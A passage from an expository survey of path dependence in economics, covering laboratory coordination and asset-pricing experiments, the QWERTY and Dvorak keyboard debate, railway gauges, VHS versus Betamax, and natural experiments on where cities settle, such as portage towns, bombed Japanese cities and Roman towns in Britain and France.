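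Five of the ten groups started with a median of 7 or below, and all five ended at or near 3. The other five started at 8 or above and ended at or near 12, where they earned almost twice as much per round. If the starting median were unrelated to the outcome, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 252.

With seven players, one person who chooses 8 instead of 7 can move the first median across the divide. The effect of that choice can be much easier to trace than the effect of a single purchase in Arthur's model. The game is not chaotic, though, because small differences matter only near the divide. A forecaster could do little better than chance before the first round, but after it, one who knew the payoffs would have been right about all ten groups. Crawford points out that almost any reasonable theory of learning predicts the same split, so the game provides little evidence about how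 people learn.

### How much the first round causes

The groups in these games contained different people, so their choices may have differed because of who was in them. A cautious group, for example, may choose low numbers at the start and keep choosing them whatever happened in the first round. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, tested this by setting the first rounds at random.

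In this game, a player could choose a safe option that paid $3 or a risky one that paid $5 if most of the group also chose it and $1 if not. When groups of seven people made their own history for two rounds and then split into threes, all six small groups with a good history stayed with the risky option, and all six with a bad history stayed with the safe one.

In the other version, three people played alongside four computers, which all made the same randomly chosen move and so determined the median. The three people then played one more round without the computers. All nine groups with a good history continued to do well, but only three of the ten with a bad history remained stuck. The effect of history was therefore about 30 percentage points instead of 100. This estimate is rough because there were so few groups, and its p-value was 0.08. In a test with lotteries, people who chose the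 safe option also tended to dislike risk more.

Random assignment makes this a better test of cause than comparing groups that made their own history. But the players knew that chance had determined the computers' moves and that the computers would leave, so they could learn little from a bad result about the people they were about to play with. In a real market, the people who made the early choices are often still there, and their past behaviour is a guide to what they will do next. The true effect of history could therefore be larger than 30 points, though Al-Ubaydli's result is a good reason not to assume it is 100.

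### When people move to the better platform

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) looked for lock-in where its critics thought it unlikely. Participants chose between two platforms, each of which became more valuable as more people used it. Even when the worse platform came first, participants moved to the better one once it was available, so the markets did not lock in to the worse platform.

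Leaving a bad equilibrium was much harder in the coordination games, so this result need not contradict them. Suppose a continental divide group has settled at 3. A player who jumps to 12 alone loses $1 instead of earning 60 cents, and the median does not move. To move it to 12, at least four of the seven have to jump in the same round, without talking to each other. In Hossain and Morgan's small markets, participants could compare the platforms and choose again each round, so trying the better one was a manageable risk. Buyers in Arthur's model cannot do this because they choose only once.

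Larger stakes would not necessarily help a group leave the worse equilibrium. In the continental divide game, the difference between the two equilibria is at most $7.80 per person over 15 rounds. Multiplying all payoffs by a thousand would increase the gain from moving together and the loss from moving alone by the same factor. Outside the laboratory, however, large stakes give people a reason to organise. Firms can talk, sign contracts or set up a standards committee, and the owner of a better technology can pay the first users to switch. Most coordination experiments forbid communication and have no such owner.

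In a 1993 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 18 people bid for nine places before each round of the median game. Since a group at effort 7 earns $1.30 each and a group at effort 6 only $1.20, paying $1.25 makes sense only for someone who expects the group to choose 7, and each buyer can infer that the others expect this too. The auction led groups to the best equilibrium without any discussion. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that markets can find a way out of a bad equilibrium, at least when everyone knows the payoffs and a price can reveal what people expect. The experiment does not cover technologies whose advantages nobody knows yet.

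### Price forecasts in identical markets

In financial markets, prices depend partly on what people expect them to be. In *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005) asked groups of six people to forecast a share price for about 50 rounds. A computer turned their forecasts into trades and calculated the price, and participants earned more for more accurate forecasts. They knew the interest rate and the average dividend, so they could have worked out the share's fundamental value. With an average dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%, for example, that value is 3/0.05 = 60.

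Markets with the same rules behaved differently. In some, the price moved slowly towards the fundamental value. In others it swung up and down throughout, or swung widely at first and then calmed down. Within each group, participants' forecasts became similar, and many participants extended recent trends, like the trend followers in Brock and Hommes's model.

These markets included computer traders who bet on a return to the fundamental value. *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008) removed them, and prices swung much more widely. Most markets formed large bubbles, with prices that could exceed ten times the fundamental value.

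Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) isolated the role of feedback in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*. Let *f* be the average forecast. Apart from small random shocks, the price in the two kinds of market was

*p* = 60 + (20/21)(*f* − 60) with positive feedback

*p* = 60 − (20/21)(*f* − 60) with negative feedback

Both markets have the same equilibrium, 60, and respond equally strongly to forecasts. If everyone forecasts 70, the price with positive feedback is about 69.5, so everyone is nearly right and has little reason to change their forecast. With negative feedback the price is about 50.5, so everyone is badly wrong. The six markets with negative feedback soon settled near 60. In the seven with positive feedback, prices usually drifted or swung around 60 for much longer. Share prices tend to have positive feedback because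 people who expect a rise buy shares, which helps to cause the rise. Goods that take time to produce tend to have negative feedback because producers who expect a high price make more, which lowers the price.

The comparison gives strong evidence that the sign of the feedback affects stability. It is less clear why markets with the same feedback behaved differently. As in the coordination games, each market contained different people, and the experimenters did not assign their first forecasts at random. One group may have swung more because of an early run of prices, or because it had more trend followers. Fifty rounds are also too few to distinguish chaos reliably from irregular swings with other causes.

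Most participants in such experiments are students, and in these they only made forecasts. They could not run out of money, refuse to trade or bring in a professional investor. In a real market, losses would remove some trend followers, while borrowed money and forced sales could make price swings larger. The experiments therefore cannot establish how often real share prices form bubbles. They do show that people can keep a price far from its fundamental value for many rounds, even with enough information to calculate that value.

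## Case histories of technical standards

Nobody can rerun the 1880s with a different typewriter keyboard, so a historian who thinks an accident decided a standard has to work out from documents what would have happened without the accident.

To show that a technical standard is path dependent, one needs evidence that buyers had real alternatives when it emerged, that some event unrelated to its long-run merits put it ahead, and that feedback kept it there. Anyone who also calls the outcome inefficient has to show that a better option existed and that its benefits exceeded the cost of moving to it.

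### How QWERTY became the standard keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed the QWERTY keyboard with several partners, and the arms maker E. Remington and Sons put it on sale in 1874. The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Many rivals followed. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer had no typebars, the metal arms that swing letters onto the paper, and came with an "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which are enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, and over the next decade the main makers of machines without typebars offered it too.

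David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing. Teachers of touch typing used Remingtons with QWERTY keyboards from the start, so offices that wanted trained typists bought QWERTY machines, and learners chose the keyboard that most offices had. Employers had little reason to teach another layout, because a typist could take the skill to a different firm. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists already knew.

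*On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) provides some support for the view that typing instruction helped establish QWERTY. Elizabeth Longley presented an eight-finger typing method in Cincinnati in 1882, taught it at her own school there and published lessons for Remington machines. The paper also points to another possible cause. In 1893 the firm behind the Remington helped set up a holding company for five leading typewriter makers, including the maker of the rival Caligraph. All five adopted QWERTY, and by 1898 it was the standard. The two explanations are compatible, since a trust that wanted a single layout would have had good reason to pick the one most typists knew. Both place the decisive years in the 1890s, so the dates don't help distinguish between them.

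Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the whole QWERTY story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and summarised their case for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). In a popular version of the story, QWERTY won because of an 1888 contest in Cincinnati, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, beat a man who hunted for each key on a Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests and demonstrations. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph. McGurrin had won a New York contest the previous summer with 95.8 words a minute.

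This refutes the popular version, but Puffert points out that it does not affect David's argument, which rests on typing lessons rather than one contest. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any did so while QWERTY was taking over. David showed that independent teachers used QWERTY, but not what share of all typists they taught. Neither side has documented how many people learned from manufacturers and how many from independent schools. Those figures would be better evidence about the 1890s than any later speed trial.

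### Whether the layout was an accident

The usual explanation of the QWERTY layout is that it prevented jams. In early Remingtons the typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars tended to collide if a typist struck them in quick succession. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, tested this explanation on the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Typing the book on the original machine would bring neighbouring letter bars together 146 times, or about once every 1,000 words. With the letters in alphabetical order, it would happen 5,599 times, or once every 26 words.

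Yasuoka and Yasuoka reject the claim that QWERTY was designed to prevent typebars from jamming. They examined surviving machines and found the bars for E and R, the second most common pair of letters in English, only 16 degrees apart. But neighbouring bars in a circle of 44 are about 8 degrees apart, so another bar hung between E and R. In trials on an 1896 Remington, Kay found that one bar in between was enough to prevent a jam. Yasuoka and Yasuoka are more persuasive on how the layout changed over time. Telegraph companies asked for some changes, Remington's mechanics made others, and the last, in 1882, was made to get around patents. Sholes and the others may have solved the jamming problem well without following a single plan.

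In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay argued that QWERTY would beat the later Dvorak keyboard every time if history were rerun, so luck had nothing to do with its success. That may be true of a contest on early Remington typewriters, but Dvorak did not patent his layout until the 1930s. QWERTY's rival in the 1890s was the Ideal keyboard, which was used on machines that had no typebars to jam.

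Kay's account of what happened next is better evidence of lock-in. In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter whose bars struck the front of the roller, so typists could see what they were writing. This design soon replaced Remington's, in which the bars struck from below. QWERTY did not protect the new arrangement of bars against jams as it had the old one, but Underwood kept the layout.

Liebowitz and Margolis take QWERTY's spread abroad as a sign of merit, because an American head start should have counted for little in other countries. Kay's letter counts partly support them. The French, German and Italian versions each move a few letters, in ways that would have reduced jams in those languages. But the Spanish version left those letters in place. In one nineteenth-century Spanish novel, placing Z between A and S in the circle of typebars produces 1,330 letter pairs that risk a jam, while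 the French arrangement produces none. Kay tentatively suggests that nobody thought the Spanish market worth a special layout, and that American exporters then carried QWERTY there. If so, QWERTY succeeded in Spanish more because of who exported typewriters than because of how well it worked.

### How much better the Dvorak keyboard is

David's article repeated a striking claim about Dvorak's layout, that US Navy experiments had shown retraining to pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, and compared it with other trials:

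| Trial | Training on Dvorak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists, 83 hours | 75% faster than at the start; 18 typists retrained on QWERTY gained 28% |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 typists, over 100 hours | Regained their old speed, then improved less with further training than 10 QWERTY typists did |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists, 104 hours | 2.6% faster than on QWERTY |
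| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed |

The Navy trial is less decisive than it looks, partly because its organisers measured the two groups' gains differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid much of the early progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests cut the measured gain by almost half. Correcting for this would raise the QWERTY group's gain from 28% to around 50%, still short of the Dvorak group's 75%. However, the report does not explain how the Navy chose either group. Dvorak also owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion. According to Earle Strong, who ran the 1956 trial, Dvorak conducted the Navy experiment himself.

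Strong's trial had a better design, because it matched the two groups for skill and gave both further practice, but it was small. *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that its typists needed about twice as long to regain their old speed as the Navy group, for which Dvorak reported 52 hours. The trials at Western Electric and Oregon State had no group practising on QWERTY, so they cannot show how much typists would have improved with the same hours on their old keyboard.

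Studies of hand and finger movements avoid the problem of choosing typists. Kay notes that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) estimated about 5% from a computer simulation of expert typing, which they thought too small to justify a change. Norman later raised his estimate to about 10%, which Puffert accepts. Liebowitz and Margolis see no clear advantage in these figures, while Kay objects that in a competitive market even 2% should normally help a product to win. The disputed range is therefore from zero to about 10%, well below the 20–40% in the Apple advertisement that David quoted.

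The value of a gain that size depends on who is learning. Suppose retraining takes a typist 100 working hours and then makes her 5% faster. She needs 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time, which is about a year of full-time work. With a 2.3% gain she needs more than two years, and with a 10% gain about six months. An employer might still accept the retraining, but not if Strong was right that the same hours of QWERTY practice bring a larger gain.

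A beginner has no old speed to regain, so even a small advantage makes Dvorak worth learning if she can find a job with a Dvorak machine. Beginners and employers would have had to switch together, which was a bigger obstacle than the machines themselves. Converting a machine cost about $5 in the 1930s, and Time reported that most manufacturers offered the layout but had sold only 1,000 machines with it. The retraining trials therefore support Liebowitz and Margolis's view that existing typists were right to stay with QWERTY, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the world would have been slightly better off if a different keyboard had won in the 1890s.

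### Railway gauge as many regional histories

Railway gauge is stronger evidence of path dependence than QWERTY, because many regions chose a gauge separately. Engineers' opinions kept changing. From the late 1830s many wanted broader track than Stephenson's, to make room for more powerful locomotives. By the 1860s changes in locomotive design had removed much of that advantage, and some engineers preferred narrow track, which could follow tighter curves and so needed fewer bridges and tunnels in rough country. Puffert finds that the gauge introduced in a new region often depended on who happened to be in charge.

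North America had six railway gauges in widespread use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three regional standards each. Terrain and technology do not explain this pattern well. If they had determined the outcome, gauges should have changed as engineering did, and neighbouring regions with similar needs should have the same gauge. Wherever a region has replaced several gauges with one, it has kept one of the earliest.

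The cost of this history comes more from differences in gauge between regions than from the width of Stephenson's track. Even engineers who would prefer a broader gauge do not think the gain worth the cost of conversion. Where two gauges meet, however, the break hampers every through journey. Railways have often resolved these differences themselves. North American companies agreed on a common gauge soon after long-distance traffic grew, and Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. Spain has not converted, because doing so would cost an estimated $5 billion, although keeping its separate gauge has become more expensive as trade with the rest of Europe has grown.

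These mistakes were expensive, but few people could have avoided them. Most early builders planned local lines and had no reason to expect that their track would later join a continental network, so Puffert blames limited foresight rather than market failure.

### Video recorders and an early lead that did not last

Arthur used video recorders as an example of luck magnified by feedback. In his account, published in 1990, the VHS and Betamax formats came out at about the same time with similar market shares, and small early gains tipped the market to VHS. But Liebowitz and Margolis show that Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA started selling VHS machines there in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

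The main difference between Betamax and VHS was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted its Betamax cassette to be no bigger than a paperback, while the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. When Betamax could record for two hours, VHS could record for four, long enough for an American football game. Buyers who chose VHS did not give up a better picture for the longer recording time. In four reviews by *Consumer Reports*, VHS had the better picture twice, Betamax had it once, and they tied once.

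Positive feedback also favored VHS over Betamax. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that rental shops stocked more films in the more popular format, which drew more buyers to it. The rental market developed only after VHS had a strong lead, so this feedback can explain why Betamax disappeared but not why it fell behind. Before the rental market developed, manufacturers and distributors had backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

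Scholars still dispute how long VHS's advantage in playing time would have mattered. Betamax reached five hours by the early 1980s. If buyers only needed enough tape to record a football game, its shortcoming lasted only a few years but had a permanent effect, and the outcome was path dependent. Liebowitz later replied that a larger cassette is always better, because for any given playing time the tape can run faster and give a sharper picture. VHS also won in Europe and Japan, which makes bad luck in American marketing an unlikely explanation. However, the same companies competed there with the same cassettes, so these wins do not show what would have happened if Sony had chosen a larger one.

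### Britain's coal wagons and the case for real inefficiency

British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen had mocked the wagons in 1915. Collieries owned many of them, an arrangement that had suited both the collieries and the railways in the mid-nineteenth century. Regulation protected the owners by requiring railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay high compensation.

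Puffert reports two opposing studies of small railway wagons. Van Vleck defended the wagons as a way to make small deliveries without expensive road haulage. Scott found that few customers benefited from small deliveries, and estimated that large modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. Van Vleck's estimate of the savings was much smaller, mainly because it was based on unchanged ownership and regulation.

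A return of 24% is far more than anyone has shown for switching keyboard layouts. The railways passed it up because they would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and compensation would have taken much of the savings. After the Second World War, the government nationalised the railways and the mines, and the old wagons soon disappeared.

The small wagons made sense when the collieries bought them, so no accident is needed to explain their adoption. They became inefficient later, when the rules stayed the same after conditions changed. Of the cases here, this is also the best candidate for a mistake that someone could have corrected at the time, the only kind that Liebowitz and Margolis count as market failure. Whether it qualifies depends on the cost of changing the rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate. The quick replacement of the wagons after nationalisation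 shows that the technical obstacles were modest, but buying out the owners in 1920 might have been slow and expensive.

### Reactors, cars and technologies that nobody developed

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. According to Cowan's 1990 account, as summarised by Puffert, the United States developed this design for submarines and rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Engineers then gained experience with it, which made it the sensible choice for each new station. Cowan argued that there were good scientific reasons to think other designs might have been better had they been developed as much.

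The first part of this history meets the test well, since politics gave the design its lead and experience preserved it. The claim that a rival would have been better is much harder to check. Nobody spent comparable sums on the other designs, so no one knows what they would have cost after decades of improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same objection to the idea that electric cars might have been better around 1900. They call such claims impossible to refute because the claims depend on what engineers would have learned from research that never took place.

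Electric cars have since returned with far better batteries, which shows that petrol's dominance was not permanent. But a carmaker in 1910 may not have been able to develop such batteries, because they rely on decades of later chemistry and electronics.

### Standards that people have forgotten

Writers on path dependence tend to pick puzzling cases. QWERTY became famous because it looks odd, and historians have little reason to study a standard that puzzles nobody. If industries settled a thousand standards and twenty turned out badly, economists looking for puzzles might find all twenty and write about nothing else. Their readers could then conclude that markets usually choose badly, even though 98% of the choices were sound. David acknowledged in 1985 that the QWERTY story alone could not establish how much of the world works this way.

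Overturned standards are easy to forget. On personal computers, Microsoft's DOS replaced the CP/M operating system, and Windows later replaced DOS. Remington sold well over 100,000 of its No. 2 typewriters, whose typebars struck from below, but Underwood's design displaced them within a few years of QWERTY becoming the standard keyboard. Typists could move to an Underwood without relearning anything, just as people could keep their hardware when they moved from DOS to Windows. These examples suggest that a standard is much easier to replace when users can keep the skills and equipment in which they have invested most.

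The choice of cases can also favour sceptics of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis have collected examples of better software that easily won its market, but like QWERTY, these examples were not chosen at random. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, reports their view that nobody has satisfactorily documented a harmful lock-in. But if people usually correct the mistakes that are worth correcting, a historian who looks only at current standards will find few such mistakes, however many there once were. An unbiased estimate would need a list of contests between standards chosen without regard to their outcomes.

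Cowan and Gunby's study of pest control, which Puffert describes, allows more comparison than the famous cases do, because farmers make the same choice in many places. Some spray chemicals, while others rely partly on insects that eat the pests. Spray drifting from a neighbour's field can kill those insects, so a farmer does best to use the same method as the farms nearby, and whole districts settle on one or the other. Farmers have sometimes changed methods when new pests arrived or old ones became resistant to the chemicals.

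## Natural experiments on where cities and industries settle

Cities allow a fairer test of path dependence than famous standards do, because a researcher can choose sites from a map without knowing which prospered. A city may owe its position to geography, such as a harbour or a fertile plain that would attract people whatever had happened before. History may also matter, because firms and workers gain from being close to one another, so newcomers go where others already are. These gains, called agglomeration economies, are a form of positive feedback.

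Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, ranked 39 Japanese regions by population density over some 8,000 years, using counts of archaeological sites for the Stone Age. The 1998 ranking has a correlation of 0.31 with the Stone Age ranking, 0.71 with that of 725 and 0.83 with that of 1600. Either good harbours and plains or lasting early leads could have caused this stability, and population records alone cannot separate the two explanations.

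Two kinds of natural experiment provide stronger evidence. Some remove a city's original advantage but leave the city standing. If people stay, the lost advantage cannot be what keeps them there. Others destroy a city but leave its geography intact. If people then settle elsewhere, geography alone did not determine where they lived. If they come back, the result is ambiguous, because the site may be the best one available or people may return because they expect everyone else to. A shopkeeper who expects customers to go back to the old centre reopens there, which helps bring them back, even if a site two miles away would have served equally well.

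### Cities that outlived their rapids

In colonial Virginia, tobacco growers upstream of the falls on the James River sent their crop down in canoe-like boats. Ocean-going ships could sail upriver only as far as the falls, so traders met there. Financial services followed, and the settlement became Richmond. The city stayed where it was even after canals and railways let cargo bypass the falls in the nineteenth century.

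Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, tested whether Richmond is typical. Portage means carrying a boat or its cargo overland around an obstacle. In the south-eastern United States, rivers usually have their last rapids where they cross the fall line, the boundary between the Piedmont and the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin counted every crossing of a major river as a portage site, whether or not they could confirm that anyone had traded there, to avoid selecting only the sites that had succeeded. Portage work later almost vanished. In 1880 the average county at a crossing had 13.1% of the water-transport jobs along its river, and in 1930 it had 2.6%.

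Bleakley and Lin compared places within 15 miles of a point where a river crosses the fall line with other places in the same river basins, controlling for the general benefits of being near a river or the fall line. In 2000, census tracts near a crossing had about three times the population density of comparable tracts. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.6 to 6 times, but county data give a similar ratio of 2.5, and satellite images show that these areas are about two thirds brighter at night.

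Differences between the crossings also fit the trade explanation. A larger drainage area above the falls once meant more farmers to trade with, and doubling that area is associated with a population density about 38% higher today. Augusta, at the falls of the Savannah River, is roughly ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, at the falls of the much smaller Ogeechee. The Mississippi crosses the fall line too, but it carries so much water that no rapids form there, and no city stands at the crossing.

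The density of portage counties relative to others was about 1.6 times as high in 1950–2000 as in 1790–1870, even though the rapids had lost their value. If geography were all that mattered, the portage cities should have shrunk relative to other places. In recent decades they have grown at about the same rate as other places of similar density.

Bleakley and Lin found little sign that old investments, such as a stock of sound houses that made living there cheap, would have kept people in portage cities without agglomeration economies. Few of today's houses date from the portage era, and such houses make up a smaller share of housing in portage cities than elsewhere. Housing also costs about the same there as in other places of similar density. Bleakley and Lin could not rule out some other durable asset, but it is more likely that the rapids first determined where people gathered and that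 people have benefited from gathering there ever since. The land around the fall line is fairly uniform, so Richmond, for example, would probably have done just as well a few miles up or down the river, and this history may have left the region very little worse off.

### An air hub that did not move back

Berlin had the busiest airport in Europe in 1937, with 30.8% of German air passengers, while Frankfurt had 9.5%. By 1988, after four decades in which East Germany surrounded West Berlin, Frankfurt had 36.5% of West German traffic and Berlin had 8.4%. Germany reunited in 1990 and its parliament voted the next year to return to Berlin, but the air hub stayed in Frankfurt.

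Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, compared trends in the Berlin and Frankfurt airports' shares. After division, Berlin's yearly change in share fell by about three percentage points relative to Frankfurt's. Reunification had no detectable effect on the trends up to 2002 (p = 0.85).

Redding and colleagues checked whether Frankfurt had simply become the better site by looking at where passengers came from. Frankfurt had almost 24 million departing passengers in 2002, but only 4.55 million of them had started their journey within 50 kilometres of the airport, fewer than Berlin's 5.07 million. Almost half of Frankfurt's departing passengers were changing planes, which they did there because it was the hub. Distances to foreign destinations hardly differed between German cities. Redding and colleagues also estimated that moving the hub would be worth at most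 about 0.9 billion euros in total if the move attracted 2.5 million extra passengers a year. Berlin's planned new terminals were projected to cost 2 billion euros, even though they would be at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt.

Other countries provide a rough counterfactual. Of 16 western European countries, Germany was the only one whose largest airport in 1937 was no longer the largest in 2002, and the only one whose largest airport was not in its largest city. Berlin therefore very probably lost the hub because Germany was divided.

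It is less clear why Frankfurt became Germany's main air hub. Before the war, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne had about as many passengers as Frankfurt. Redding and colleagues think the US military's 1948 choice of Frankfurt as the European terminal for its transport flights is the most likely reason. The airport then became the main base for the Berlin airlift and gained a second runway. Because the airports had been so similar in size, a single decision could plausibly have determined which became the hub.

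One would most expect lock-in at an air hub, since runways are expensive and each new route makes the others more useful, so manufacturing is a harder test. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied cotton spinning in France during the Napoleonic Wars, when the blockade cut the usual trade routes from Britain. British yarn became much harder to get in northern France than in the south, which gave northern spinners more protection from their strongest competitors. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more, and still had more of it long after the wars. They also had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

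British cotton towns had the opposite experience when the American Civil War cut off their raw material. Lin and Rauch (2020), in *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?*, report Hanlon's finding that these towns lost population compared with towns that made wool, linen or silk, and that the loss persisted well after the war. The two cases suggest that a few years of good or bad luck can affect an industry's location for decades.

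### Bombed cities that recovered

The Allied bombing of Japan was a far greater shock, but it had much less lasting effect on where people lived. The median city among the 66 that American bombers targeted lost half its built-up area. About 80% of the 303 cities in Davis and Weinstein's sample escaped almost untouched, many for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Sapporo, for example, was largely out of range, and cloud over the primary target for the second atomic bomb led the bomber to drop it on Nagasaki instead.

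Davis and Weinstein estimated how much of a wartime loss each city later made up:

growth after 1947 = *c* × growth from 1940 to 1947 + other influences

A *c* of 0 means the loss was permanent, and −1 means the city recovered completely. Because population also changed for other reasons during the war, they used only the part of wartime growth predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings. After allowing for prewar growth, *c* was −0.76 for the period up to 1960 and −1.03 for the period up to 1965, so a typical city recovered about three quarters of its loss in 13 years and all of it in 18. The later estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so the true recovery by 1965 may have been only about 70%.

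Government money explains little of this recovery. The most heavily destroyed cities grew by between 55% and 96%, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees don't fully explain the recovery either. The atomic bomb killed more than a fifth of Hiroshima's population, yet the city returned to its pre-war trend, though more slowly than most.

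Davis and Weinstein concluded that geography largely determines which places in Japan are crowded, while agglomeration economies help determine how crowded they get. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), they studied eight individual manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and again found no support for the idea that a large enough shock could move a city to a different equilibrium.

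Redding and colleagues doubt that bombing is a strong test of path dependence. People choose where to live and invest based on their expectations about the future, which a temporary shock may not change. Roads, surviving buildings and property rights also encourage them to rebuild in the same place. The division of Germany, by contrast, lasted over 40 years, and most people expected it to be permanent.

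Germany's bombed cities provide some support for this objection. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* summarises a study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, who found that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did but East German cities did not. Geography is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups kept their rivers and plains. The difference may reflect how freely people and firms could choose where to go under each political system.

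### Expectations in Hiroshima

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, studied recovery within Hiroshima after the atomic bomb, which destroyed almost every structure within two kilometres of the centre but did much less damage on the outskirts. The centre had been the busiest part of the city and became the emptiest, but within five years it was the main hub again.

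Altitude, access to water and other measurable site features do not explain the recovery. Takeda and Yamagishi therefore built a model in which people look ahead when choosing where to live and work, and benefit from having others nearby. They estimated it from residents' choices between 1955 and 1975, and it reproduced the 1950 pattern well. When they removed the benefits of density, the model no longer predicted that the centre would recover.

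With those benefits restored, the model has at least two equilibria: one in which the centre recovers because people expect it to and move there, and one in which it stays empty because people expect that and stay away. Bouchaud's restaurant has a full state and an empty state for a similar reason, but its guests respond to current attendance, while Hiroshima's residents respond to their expectations. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that the tram network, the ruined castle, the government's plans and people's claims to their old plots made the old centre the natural place to expect a revival.

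The second equilibrium, in which Hiroshima's centre stayed empty, exists only in the model. The result also concerns districts within a city, so it does not show that people could have abandoned Hiroshima for Okayama. But it does make Hiroshima's recovery weaker evidence that geography determines where people settle.

Cancelled roads give more direct evidence that expectations matter. In the early 1950s American planners mapped urban highways, many of which were never built. Lin and Rauch report that many neighbourhoods on the abandoned routes declined through the 1950s and 1960s and remained depressed for a decade or more after the cancellations in the 1970s. Since these roads were never built, the expectation of them may have caused the decline. However, planners may have chosen neighbourhoods that were already declining.

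### Roman towns in Britain and France

Britain had no working towns for about 150 years, from around 450 to 600, a much longer break than the few years Japan's cities spent in ruins. The Romans had built similar towns on both sides of the Channel, but those in Britain collapsed after the legions left around 410, while many in France survived under the Franks. When towns grew again in Britain, few people had property, businesses or plans that tied them to the Roman sites.

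*Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2013) used this difference to compare three possibilities. If the best sites had never changed, later towns in both countries should stand on Roman sites. If the best sites had changed and towns always followed them, both countries' towns should have moved. If towns stay put as long as they survive, only Britain's should have moved.

The results fit the third possibility. Michaels and Rauch divided the land into one-kilometre squares and located 74 Roman towns in Britain and 167 in France. For each country, they calculated how much more likely a later town was near a Roman site than elsewhere. From the early Middle Ages until about 1700, this ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. Today 16 of France's 20 largest cities are near Roman towns, compared with 3 of Britain's 20 largest.

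The value of different sites changed between Roman times and the Middle Ages. Roman towns depended on roads, which the army used in all weathers. In the Middle Ages, better boats made sites on the coast, or on a river that led to it, more useful. British towns were about two and a half times as likely to have such access in the Middle Ages as in Roman times, while the share of French towns with access had hardly risen. Many French towns without good access had a better site within 25 kilometres. Even in 1700, 42% of France's urban population lived without good access to the coast, compared with 13% of Britain's.

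Staying where they were seems to have hurt the French towns. In both countries, towns that had coastal access in 1200 grew faster over the following five or six centuries, and people dug expensive canals to towns that lacked it. There is little sign that history led to a worse result for the portage cities or the Frankfurt hub, but there is for these French towns. They are an example of the inefficient outcome that critics of the QWERTY story asked for, although moving a medieval city might have cost even more than leaving it where it was.

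Only one of the two countries lost its towns, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Michaels and Rauch dealt with the most obvious ones. The gap remains when they compare Britain only with northern France, and when they allow coasts, rivers and hills to matter differently in each country. Towns in the two countries stayed put to a similar degree from the Iron Age to Roman times and again from the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution, so British sites were not always less stable. A comparison within France avoids the differences between the countries. French towns that had a bishop in the fourth century were much more likely to survive to the present than those without one, which did about as badly as British towns.

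### When geography decides and when history does

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in terrain. Japan is mountainous, and its few coastal plains are far better places for a city than the land around them. The American South and Midwest are flatter and offer many sites of similar quality. As in Arthur's model, chance matters most when the options are nearly equal. Lin and Rauch point to the same pattern within cities: rich neighbourhoods tend to stay rich in Los Angeles, which has hills and a coastline, while in flat Dallas their location shifts from one decade to the next.

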